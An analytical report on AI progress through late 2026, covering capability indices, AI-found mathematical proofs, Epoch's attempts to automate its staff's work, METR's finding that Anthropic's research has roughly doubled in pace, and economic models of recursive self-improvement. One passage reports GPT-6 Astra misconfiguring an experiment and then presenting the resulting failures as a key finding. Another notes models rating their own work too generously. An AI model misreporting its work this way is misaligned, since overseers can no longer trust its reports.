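The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch set the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by autumn 2026. The gain was 36 points in a little over two years, or roughly 15 a year. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the index rose at a similar rate until Mythos Preview jumped above the trend.

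GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 164, equals less than two months of progress at 15 points a year. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics part of the index, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164. The software score is probably more useful for judging how soon AI will automate AI research.

Todd notes that Epoch AI dates a faster trend in the index from early 2024. Epoch looked for acceleration in several measures and found it in three, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those subjects, which makes the subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. Epoch found no clear speed-up in a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The faster trend may therefore not extend to work that is harder to check.

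The index ranks models well, but a ten-point gain at the top may not add as much useful ability as a ten-point gain lower down. Extending the trend line to 2028 gives a score of nearly 200, and nobody knows what a model with that score could do.

### The best work: mathematics

AI has already met one of Amodei's tests for work at Nobel level, the proof of an unsolved theorem.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It implies that a known formula gives the number of primes up to n with an error of at most roughly the square root of n. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

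The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks: experts vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent programs accepted the proof.

Alpöge contributed a great deal. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. He came up with the plan to combine two ideas from a simpler problem, and he found the corresponding setting for the real one. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. Claude once proposed repeating a key construction about √X times when working with numbers up to X, a suggestion Alpöge expected to astonish mathematicians.

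Alpöge guided Claude over months of repeated work, whereas most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October each came from a single prompt (Quanta Magazine, *Transformation*, cited in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

Two other results from autumn 2026 seem to have needed less guidance. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. OpenAI released an AI-made refutation with a Lean proof on 26 October, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input.

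In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, contrary to the value of 2 that many researchers had expected. Multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices therefore takes about n^2.25 steps, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The term "AI-generated" does not specify how much OpenAI's staff steered the search.

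People had stated all three problems precisely long before the AI worked on them, so it did not have to decide what was worth proving. It also has not explained the Riemann proof in a form mathematicians can absorb. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects that people will probably need years to distill the ideas.

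In mathematics and theoretical computer science, the best AI work now matches or exceeds that of top experts on problems they consider important. But a proof about prime numbers is little evidence of how well AI performs in the other fields on Amodei's list, and METR's result on philosophical arguments is evidence against comparable performance there.

### Ordinary professional work

Epoch AI has tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a collection of tasks that Epoch does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and graders hold the results to the standard for a human employee. Each task has a rubric listing what the finished work must get right, and a score of 100% means that Epoch would be content to hand the task over to a model.

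In the round published in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, at 65%. Epoch would have rejected or returned all of those pieces of work if a person had submitted them. Hong and colleagues also warn against reading the score as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may be earning the easier points. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

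GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

The November round tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models, however, reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. When graded by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on the index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the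 key findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people.

The finding that no model passed any task makes the models look slightly less capable than they are. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If an evaluator drops tasks once models can do them, only tasks that models fail will remain. Progress may also be quick. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in a single release, while OpenAI's gained none.

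The tasks come from one small research organisation, and its staff wrote the standard. Some other testers have been more impressed. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, tested GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks, using more than 20 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). It concluded that Astra belongs to a new class of fully capable AI engineers. It also reported scores of 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Both sets of results can be right, since Hong and colleagues also found that models did better at clearly defined coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. But AGI in this report's sense has to cover both kinds of work.

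### The rest of Amodei's description

Models already have most of the tools of a remote worker. Amodei also requires more skill with those tools than the most capable humans have, and the evidence does not show that they have it. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates ordinary computer programs, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is much faster but only modestly more successful, and it still misses more than a quarter of the available score.

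Current models are only partly able to work alone for hours, days or weeks. METR's estimates support many hours on well-specified software tasks at a 50% success rate, but the time horizon at an 80% success rate is much shorter, and any claim about weeks is still an extrapolation. METR also can't test whether a model asks for clarification when it should, because it designs its instructions to be unambiguous.

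METR's and Epoch's tests also take place on computers, so they provide little evidence of how well models can operate robots or laboratory equipment. The OSWorld score gives some reason for caution, because a model that often fails with office software could make expensive mistakes if left in charge of a laboratory.

The number of copies is easier to estimate. Todd estimates that one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5, and that all the computing power in the world could run the equivalent of about 100 million. A million copies, each working at ten times human speed, would do the work of ten million people and need about a million H100s. Larger models would need more. Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed is higher than METR's "several times faster", although METR's figure covers whole tasks and varies with the set-up.

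There is some evidence that copies of a model can work together. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, quoted by Forecasting AI Futures, describes the model starting helper agents to carry out research in parallel during long sessions. This shows that a model can divide up work, but not that a thousand copies could run a large project as well as a thousand good colleagues. METR's horizon wasn't designed to test that, since it measures coherent tasks that a team can't easily split up.

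### Why a system can prove theorems and still fail at office work

Part of the explanation is that a mathematical problem needs only one valid proof. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts, and Lean can identify a valid proof automatically. If an employer received 500 research reports and only one or two were good, someone would have to read them all to find them.

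A model could in principle do the reading itself, but Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This suggests that they are not yet reliable judges, so more attempts help much less. The same weakness makes training harder. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is difficult to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

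Professional work also has many ways to go wrong. If a report must satisfy 20 requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently, it will satisfy all 20 only about 36% of the time. Raising the rate for each requirement to 99% raises that figure to about 82%. Models could therefore look unhelpful for a long time and then become useful rather suddenly, which is a reason not to take too much comfort from Epoch's results.

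Tests with checkable answers leave out much of this, because their designers have already chosen the problem, supplied the necessary context and decided what counts as success. In follow-up work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. A program can pass its tests even if the code's owner would reject it.

How much this matters for AGI by 2028 depends on how far skill at checkable work carries over to other work. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything people can definitely test, including improving AI's ability to build AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, takes that possibility seriously but also describes a world in which AI solves the hardest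 problems in mathematics and still struggles to plan a wedding.

AI research includes both kinds of work. A computer can score how fast a program runs or how well a new model predicts unseen text, which OpenAI tracks as pretraining loss. Choosing which experiment should get a month of computing power is much harder to score, and so is noticing that a striking result comes from a wrong setting. If companies can turn enough of their research into problems that a computer can score, AI could speed up that research greatly while still failing Epoch's test.

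## How much AI is speeding up research inside AI companies

Models can be good at parts of AI research without making the research as a whole go much faster. Until autumn 2026, nearly all the evidence on whether research was speeding up came from the AI companies' own reports. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that drew on private data. METR estimated that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for most of the change. The evidence for a speed-up is fairly good, but the evidence about its cause is mostly secret, and outsiders who have tried to work out the cause from public figures disagree widely.

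### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied headcount, the staff's use of AI, training compute (the computing power used to train models), and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's systems.

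METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, while its chief executive was urging the industry to slow down. A finding of rapid progress could help both the share sale and the case for slowing down, so it is useful that an outside group made the estimate.

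The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is around twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

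The result depends a good deal on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would be less of a problem for the 1.9 estimate.

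Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a different explanation, in which Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Adding the recent unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. So progress at Anthropic has very probably sped up, but "twice as fast" is the middle of a wide range. The estimate also covers only tasks with clear answers, and Epoch AI's trials of its own staff's work have shown that such tasks leave out much of the work.

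METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest accounting, if the pace is 1.9 times normal, AI contributed 80% of the 0.9 increase, or about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times normal. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

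Outsiders can't check these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help its competitors move faster. Mowshowitz says the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, and Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) says they cover METR's reasons for crediting AI.

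The hidden evidence may not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. But Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Their views deserve more weight because they changed their minds after seeing private data, rather than finding what they were looking for.

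Anthropic's own public estimate was slightly lower. In August it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

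The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra explains that the company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has. Whether Anthropic has just met the threshold or is about to is unimportant to a forecaster, because none of these measurements is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

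### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have measured

OpenAI has published more detail about how its researchers use AI, but without an outside check. It released *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and a follow-up with the same title on 18 November. The figures below come from accounts of these reports in Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

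| Measure | Earlier figure | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, in dollars | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Agent work | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (mid-August) | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day |
| Delegated tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents finish unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Delegated tasks of 4–8 human hours that agents finish unaided | 13% (March) | 35% |

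The top two rows measure activity, so an agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing useful still adds a workday to the total. The figures for different dates in those rows may not be quite comparable, because the October spending figure uses the list prices that outside customers pay. Use is also very uneven. In August, researchers at the 90th percentile spent over $7,000 a day, more than ten times the median.

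The success rates are a better guide to whether agents save time. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and writing the instructions and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher has to do the whole task anyway. At a 23% success rate, delegating takes 2.8 hours on average, which saves little time. At 46% it takes 2.1 hours, so the researcher gets through such tasks about 1.4 times as fast. In this example, the gain is much smaller than the growth in spending would suggest.

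OpenAI's researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so stronger models may not account for the whole improvement.

In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were finishing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Both claims can be true if the intern needs frequent human supervision.

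OpenAI cautioned in September that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks. Researchers were then running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, according to Kahn, and several teams had stopped holding help sessions because agents now solve most of the problems. In the November interviews, researchers still complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra, which, if right, means agents have begun to contribute ideas as well as code.

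More output also requires more checking. The Rundown AI reports that the day after OpenAI released its mathematical results in October, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public measures of how much AI research and development is led by AI, how AI agents are overseen and how computing power is allocated. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, weighted by human working time, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind these figures, and models can rate their own work too generously.

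Google DeepMind's figures appear in the safety report for its Gemini 4 models. The writer Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers them closer to OpenAI's results than to METR's picture of Anthropic. He also sees DeepMind's recent recovery as evidence against AI uplift giving any company a decisive advantage. If better internal models made research much faster, the companies that had them should have widened their lead, but DeepMind's public models have closed much of the gap in six months. He acknowledges that a gap probably remains between the companies' internal models. A company can also catch up by using more chips or having better ideas, so DeepMind's recovery doesn't show how much AI helped any company's research.

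### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

Asking researchers how much faster AI makes them is the easiest way to measure the speedup, but people are bad at estimating it. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced open-source developers, who were allowed to use AI on a randomly selected portion of their tasks. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

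Those models are long out of date, so the slowdown isn't evidence about the models of 2026. The 40-point gap between the speedup developers perceived and the measured effect is more relevant, although part of it came from inexperience with the tools. When METR tried again in late 2025, developers valued AI so much that a controlled trial became impractical, according to METR's Thomas Kwa. If people refuse to do certain tasks without AI, a trial loses the tasks on which AI may help most, so the measured benefit can be too low.

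METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, asking separately about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. The median estimate was that the same tasks would have taken 3 times as long without AI. When asked how much more useful work they were producing with AI, workers gave a median answer of 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording of the question.

In a hypothetical 40-hour week, a researcher spends 30 hours on experiments that AI does not speed up and 10 hours using AI to build data displays that would have taken 90 hours by hand. The same work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher can honestly report working three times as fast. But if the displays are worth no more than 10 hours of ordinary work, AI did not make the week's output more valuable.

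Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported lower gains than any other group. The sample also had problems, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge it more accurately than the workers themselves.

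Anthropic's surveys have mostly been much cruder. The company surveyed fewer than 20 people for each of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR (2026) criticised the Opus 4.6 survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A later poll on the workplace chat service Slack reached 130 people, and in March 2026 the median reported uplift was fourfold. By October it was twelvefold, in informal polls that staff answered with emoji.

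METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli suspects that asking for a multiple encourages large answers, since people who say they are 12 times as productive might not say they are 1,100% more productive. He also estimates that a review he wrote in eight hours with AI would have taken a full working week without it, a fivefold gain on one job that was unusually well suited to AI.

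### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even an accurate figure for uplift would not be a figure for the pace of AI progress, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Greenblatt has proposed a simple formula for combining the two:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Software progress here means improvement in the methods for building models. Research compute is the computing power used for experiments, not for training the final models or serving customers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains how labour is measured. A fourfold uplift means the company would be equally happy if it lost all its AI assistance but its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Speeding up staff this way is far more useful than having four times as many, who would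 have to coordinate and would often have to wait for the same result.

The exponents mean that a gain in either input produces a smaller gain in progress.

| Change | Calculation | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes researchers 7 times as fast | 7^0.55 | 2.9 times |
| AI makes researchers 1.3 times as fast | 1.3^0.55 | 1.16 times |
| Research compute doubles | 2^0.45 | 1.37 times |
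| Uplift of 1.3 and doubled research compute | 1.16 × 1.37 | 1.6 times |

Overall progress speeds up even less, because part of it comes from training compute. In Tadepalli's calculations with Greenblatt's model, a sevenfold uplift makes overall progress about 1.6 times as fast as usual, a 1.3-fold uplift makes it about 1.1 times as fast, and doubling research compute makes it 1.24 times as fast. METR estimates that AI's part of the speedup is about 1.7 times. A sevenfold uplift would therefore nearly explain METR's finding, but a 1.3-fold uplift would explain very little of it.

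Cotra works backwards from METR's result. If software and training compute each normally supply half of progress, and training compute grows as usual, software progress has to triple for total progress to double. If software supplies two-thirds, software progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up. She then assumes that labour and research compute matter equally, so labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9. With Greenblatt's exponents, the range would be about 3.5 to 7.4.

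She then raises the estimate further, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and keeping up the new pace then takes more labour. Her rough guess for today is a tenfold uplift, as though each researcher had ten days for every day that passed. She is surprised by how well this fits the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report. But the staff figure comes from an emoji poll, and the match adds little support because people in METR's survey gave inflated answers even to more careful questions.

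Kwa starts from code output, which is easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic added that this almost certainly exaggerates the productivity gain. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding, Kwa's simplest model gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

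For an eightfold rise in code, the uplift stays close to 2.8 even if code and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other than this model assumes. If they are poor substitutes, faster coding frees people for other tasks, and if they are good substitutes, people spend nearly all their time coding.

The estimate is more sensitive to what the extra code is worth. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.83 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. Dividing by it reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4. If AI also helps less with the most important code, the uplift falls to about 1.8 to 2.1. Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa mentions METR staff who redid a project's entire statistical method for one check. His central estimate is about 2.5, though he says others at METR disagree. Models have improved since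 the spring, and he counted only help with coding, so the figure for October could well be higher, but reaching Cotra's 10 would take a fourfold increase.

### What would researchers give up to keep their AI?

Another way to test a claimed uplift is to ask what a company would give up to keep it. Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings and used a sevenfold uplift to account for them, but he changed his mind, partly because of what that number implied. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company whose staff are seven times as fast should be willing to lose 91% of its research compute to keep its AI. By his calculation, it should also be willing to dismiss 98% of its researchers. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either claim.

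OpenAI asked 101 people a question of this kind for its November report. The median respondent would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. In the formula, a 30% cut in compute reduces software progress to 0.7^0.45, or 85%, of its previous level. A researcher who is only just willing to accept that trade must think the better AI exactly offsets the loss by raising software progress 1/0.85, or 1.17, times. That corresponds to an uplift of about 1.3.

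The answer about headcount gives the same result. Tadepalli's 98% implies that useful labour grows only with the square root of the number of staff. Losing 40% of the team would then leave √0.6, or 77%, of its useful labour, and an uplift of 1.3 would make up the difference.

This is a clever check, but the 1.3 figure measures the speedup over working with GPT-5.2, already a capable coding model, rather than over working without AI. If GPT-5.2 itself made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the full uplift would be about 2. Still, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so the survey captures most of the improvement since METR's comparison period ended. The answers are also hypothetical and come from a different company, and respondents may have been reluctant to tell their employer that nearly half the team could go. Tadepalli expects that the true uplift was higher than 1.3, but not by much.

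### How much of the credit belongs to chips

If uplift was modest, something else must have helped speed up Anthropic's progress, and Tadepalli suggests it was research compute. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas ready to test would have a strong reason to give them more chips.

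In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli turns this into an estimate. If AI doubles the value of each researcher's time, he argues, the company's best response is to double research compute as well. Software progress then speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. Measured by the exponents, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. If all of METR's 80% came from this combination, AI's direct share would be 55% of 80%, or 44% of the total acceleration.

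The same formula shows what each view requires. Tadepalli's figure of 1.24 for doubled research compute implies that software supplies about two-thirds of overall progress, so for overall progress to reach 1.9 times its old rate, software progress must reach about 2.4 times its old rate. If uplift were only 1.3, research compute would have to be about five times its normal trend, which is hard to believe after a single year. If research compute had stayed on trend, uplift would have to be nearly 5. An uplift of about 2.4 would be enough if research compute also rose to 2.4 times its trend.

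These figures ignore the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so they are all somewhat too low. The middle case still looks the most plausible, because an uplift of 2.4 or a little more is close to Kwa's estimate, is not far above the value gains in METR's survey, and doesn't require researchers to be very wrong about what they would give up. The true acceleration may also be smaller than 1.9. If it is 1.4, as METR found with all developers' models, an uplift of 1.3 and doubled research compute would nearly be enough to explain it.

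We can't tell from public spending figures which of these cases is right. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Steady fourfold annual growth would have helped research before October 2025 as well as after it, so compute can explain an acceleration only if research compute started growing faster. Total spending doesn't show whether that happened, because it also includes the cost of training models and serving customers, and a company can move chips from those uses to experiments without spending more.

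A company can't rent out the chips it uses for experiments, so each additional one may cost more than the last. Tadepalli's split of 55 to 45 depends on that cost staying constant. If it rises, the company adds less research compute, and more of the gain is due to AI. In Greenblatt's formula, labour's share of the gain reaches 80% only if the cost of an extra unit of compute more than doubles every time research compute doubles. That is a steep increase, though perhaps not impossible for a company short of chips.

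Part of the dispute is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips only because AI had made them productive enough to use the extra chips, someone in METR's position could reasonably credit AI with the whole effect. Tadepalli credits AI only with the effect of the extra labour, so the two could report 80% and 44% respectively from the same data.

Anthropic can use copies of a better model as soon as it is ready, but extra research compute has to come from new data centres or from the company's other uses. If additional chips accounted for nearly half of the acceleration in 2026, Anthropic's research can keep accelerating only while the company can keep giving its researchers more chips.

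## Whether faster AI research would become a fast takeoff

If AI makes research twice as fast and the effect stays at two, a company gets two years of progress every year, but progress doesn't keep accelerating. A fast takeoff requires each improvement in the models to speed up research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identified this as the key issue and called it the return on cognitive reinvestment. Economists and forecasters have since turned it into simple equations, but the numbers that go into them are very uncertain.

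### The returns parameter

Suppose that AI does all of a company's research and the company's supply of chips is fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so software that is twice as good gives the company twice the workforce. Let A be the quality of the software and E all the research effort that has ever gone into it. A common assumption is that

A = E^r

Here r is the returns parameter. Each time total effort doubles, the software doubles in quality r times.

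Under this assumption, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the workforce also doubles each time. If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much research with twice as many researchers, so it arrives in 29% less time. If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much research, so it takes twice as long. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

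| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 512 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 12 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.7 years |

Below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing. Above 1, the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. Real software cannot do that, so a value above 1 describes a period of acceleration that ends when the software nears some physical or mathematical limit.

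The starting speed matters too. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, the company would get five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, in just over seven months, even with r at 0.8 and each doubling taking longer than the last.

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In an invented example where software efficiency triples every year, r is about 1.2 if research effort grows 2.5-fold a year and about 0.8 if it grows fourfold. The real r is hard to estimate because nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many people and chips worked on algorithms, and a moderate error in that number is enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other.

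### Where the feedback could be weak

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates three parts of the loop. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research group that has published several models of this process.

The strength of the whole loop is the product of the strengths of its three links, and progress accelerates if that product is above 1. Suppose that doubling software quality quadruples research labour, because the AI researchers become cleverer as well as more numerous. That link then has a strength of 2. If chips are fixed and Greenblatt's formula is right, the link from labour to research effort has a strength of 0.55. With r, the strength of the third link, at 1, the product is 1.1 and progress speeds up. If the first link had a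 strength of 1.5 instead, the product would be 0.83 and progress would slow.

Davidson used METR's November assessment of Anthropic to revise his view of each link. He now thinks the link from capability to labour is much stronger, because research labour seems to have grown a great deal while capability scores rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress. He raised his estimate of the link from labour to effort only slightly. He also thinks effort produces more progress than he had assumed, because METR found that factors other than AI probably helped in late 2025.

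The argument still has some force if AI labour did not cause the acceleration. Progress did get faster, so research effort must then have been more productive than expected, unless something else grew quickly at the same time, such as hiring or the supply of chips for experiments. Tadepalli suspects that the supply of chips did. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

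METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) summarises a paper that two of its researchers wrote with seven other economists. They are least certain about how much an increase in model capabilities would speed up algorithmic progress. They also list reasons an acceleration might not last. Companies could run short of data or of chips for training, running or testing models, or AI could become very good at research without becoming much better at anything else. The researchers don't consider the evidence for any of these overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They describe their own parameter estimates as a loose first draft.

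### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

A company cannot copy chips the way it copies software. How far this limits a takeoff depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, a company with enough researchers can largely work around a shortage of chips, for example by designing cheaper experiments. When σ is below 1, extra researchers eventually have nothing useful to do. Greenblatt's formula assumes that σ is exactly 1.

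The table below shows how much total research effort would grow if labour increased and compute stayed fixed. It uses the standard formula and gives labour and compute equal weight at the start.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |

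With ten times the labour, values of 0.8 and 1 give similar results, 2.7 and 3.2 respectively. With a thousand times the labour, the results differ by a factor of four, and only the result for 0.8 has a ceiling. Data from 2026 fall on the left-hand side of this table, where the results are close, but a takeoff would fall on the right.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in 2025 using two specifications. Labour and compute were substitutes in one, which would let a takeoff continue on a fixed supply of chips, but complements in the other, which would make chips a severe bottleneck. The data are not yet good enough to support either side, because a reasonable change of method reverses the result.

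METR's assessment narrows the range a little. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed while training compute grew no faster than before. Davidson takes this as evidence against the most extreme bottleneck, in which extra labour hardly helps. He finds it more plausible that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, but the new data don't test that. In the table, such a cap corresponds to a σ somewhat below 1.

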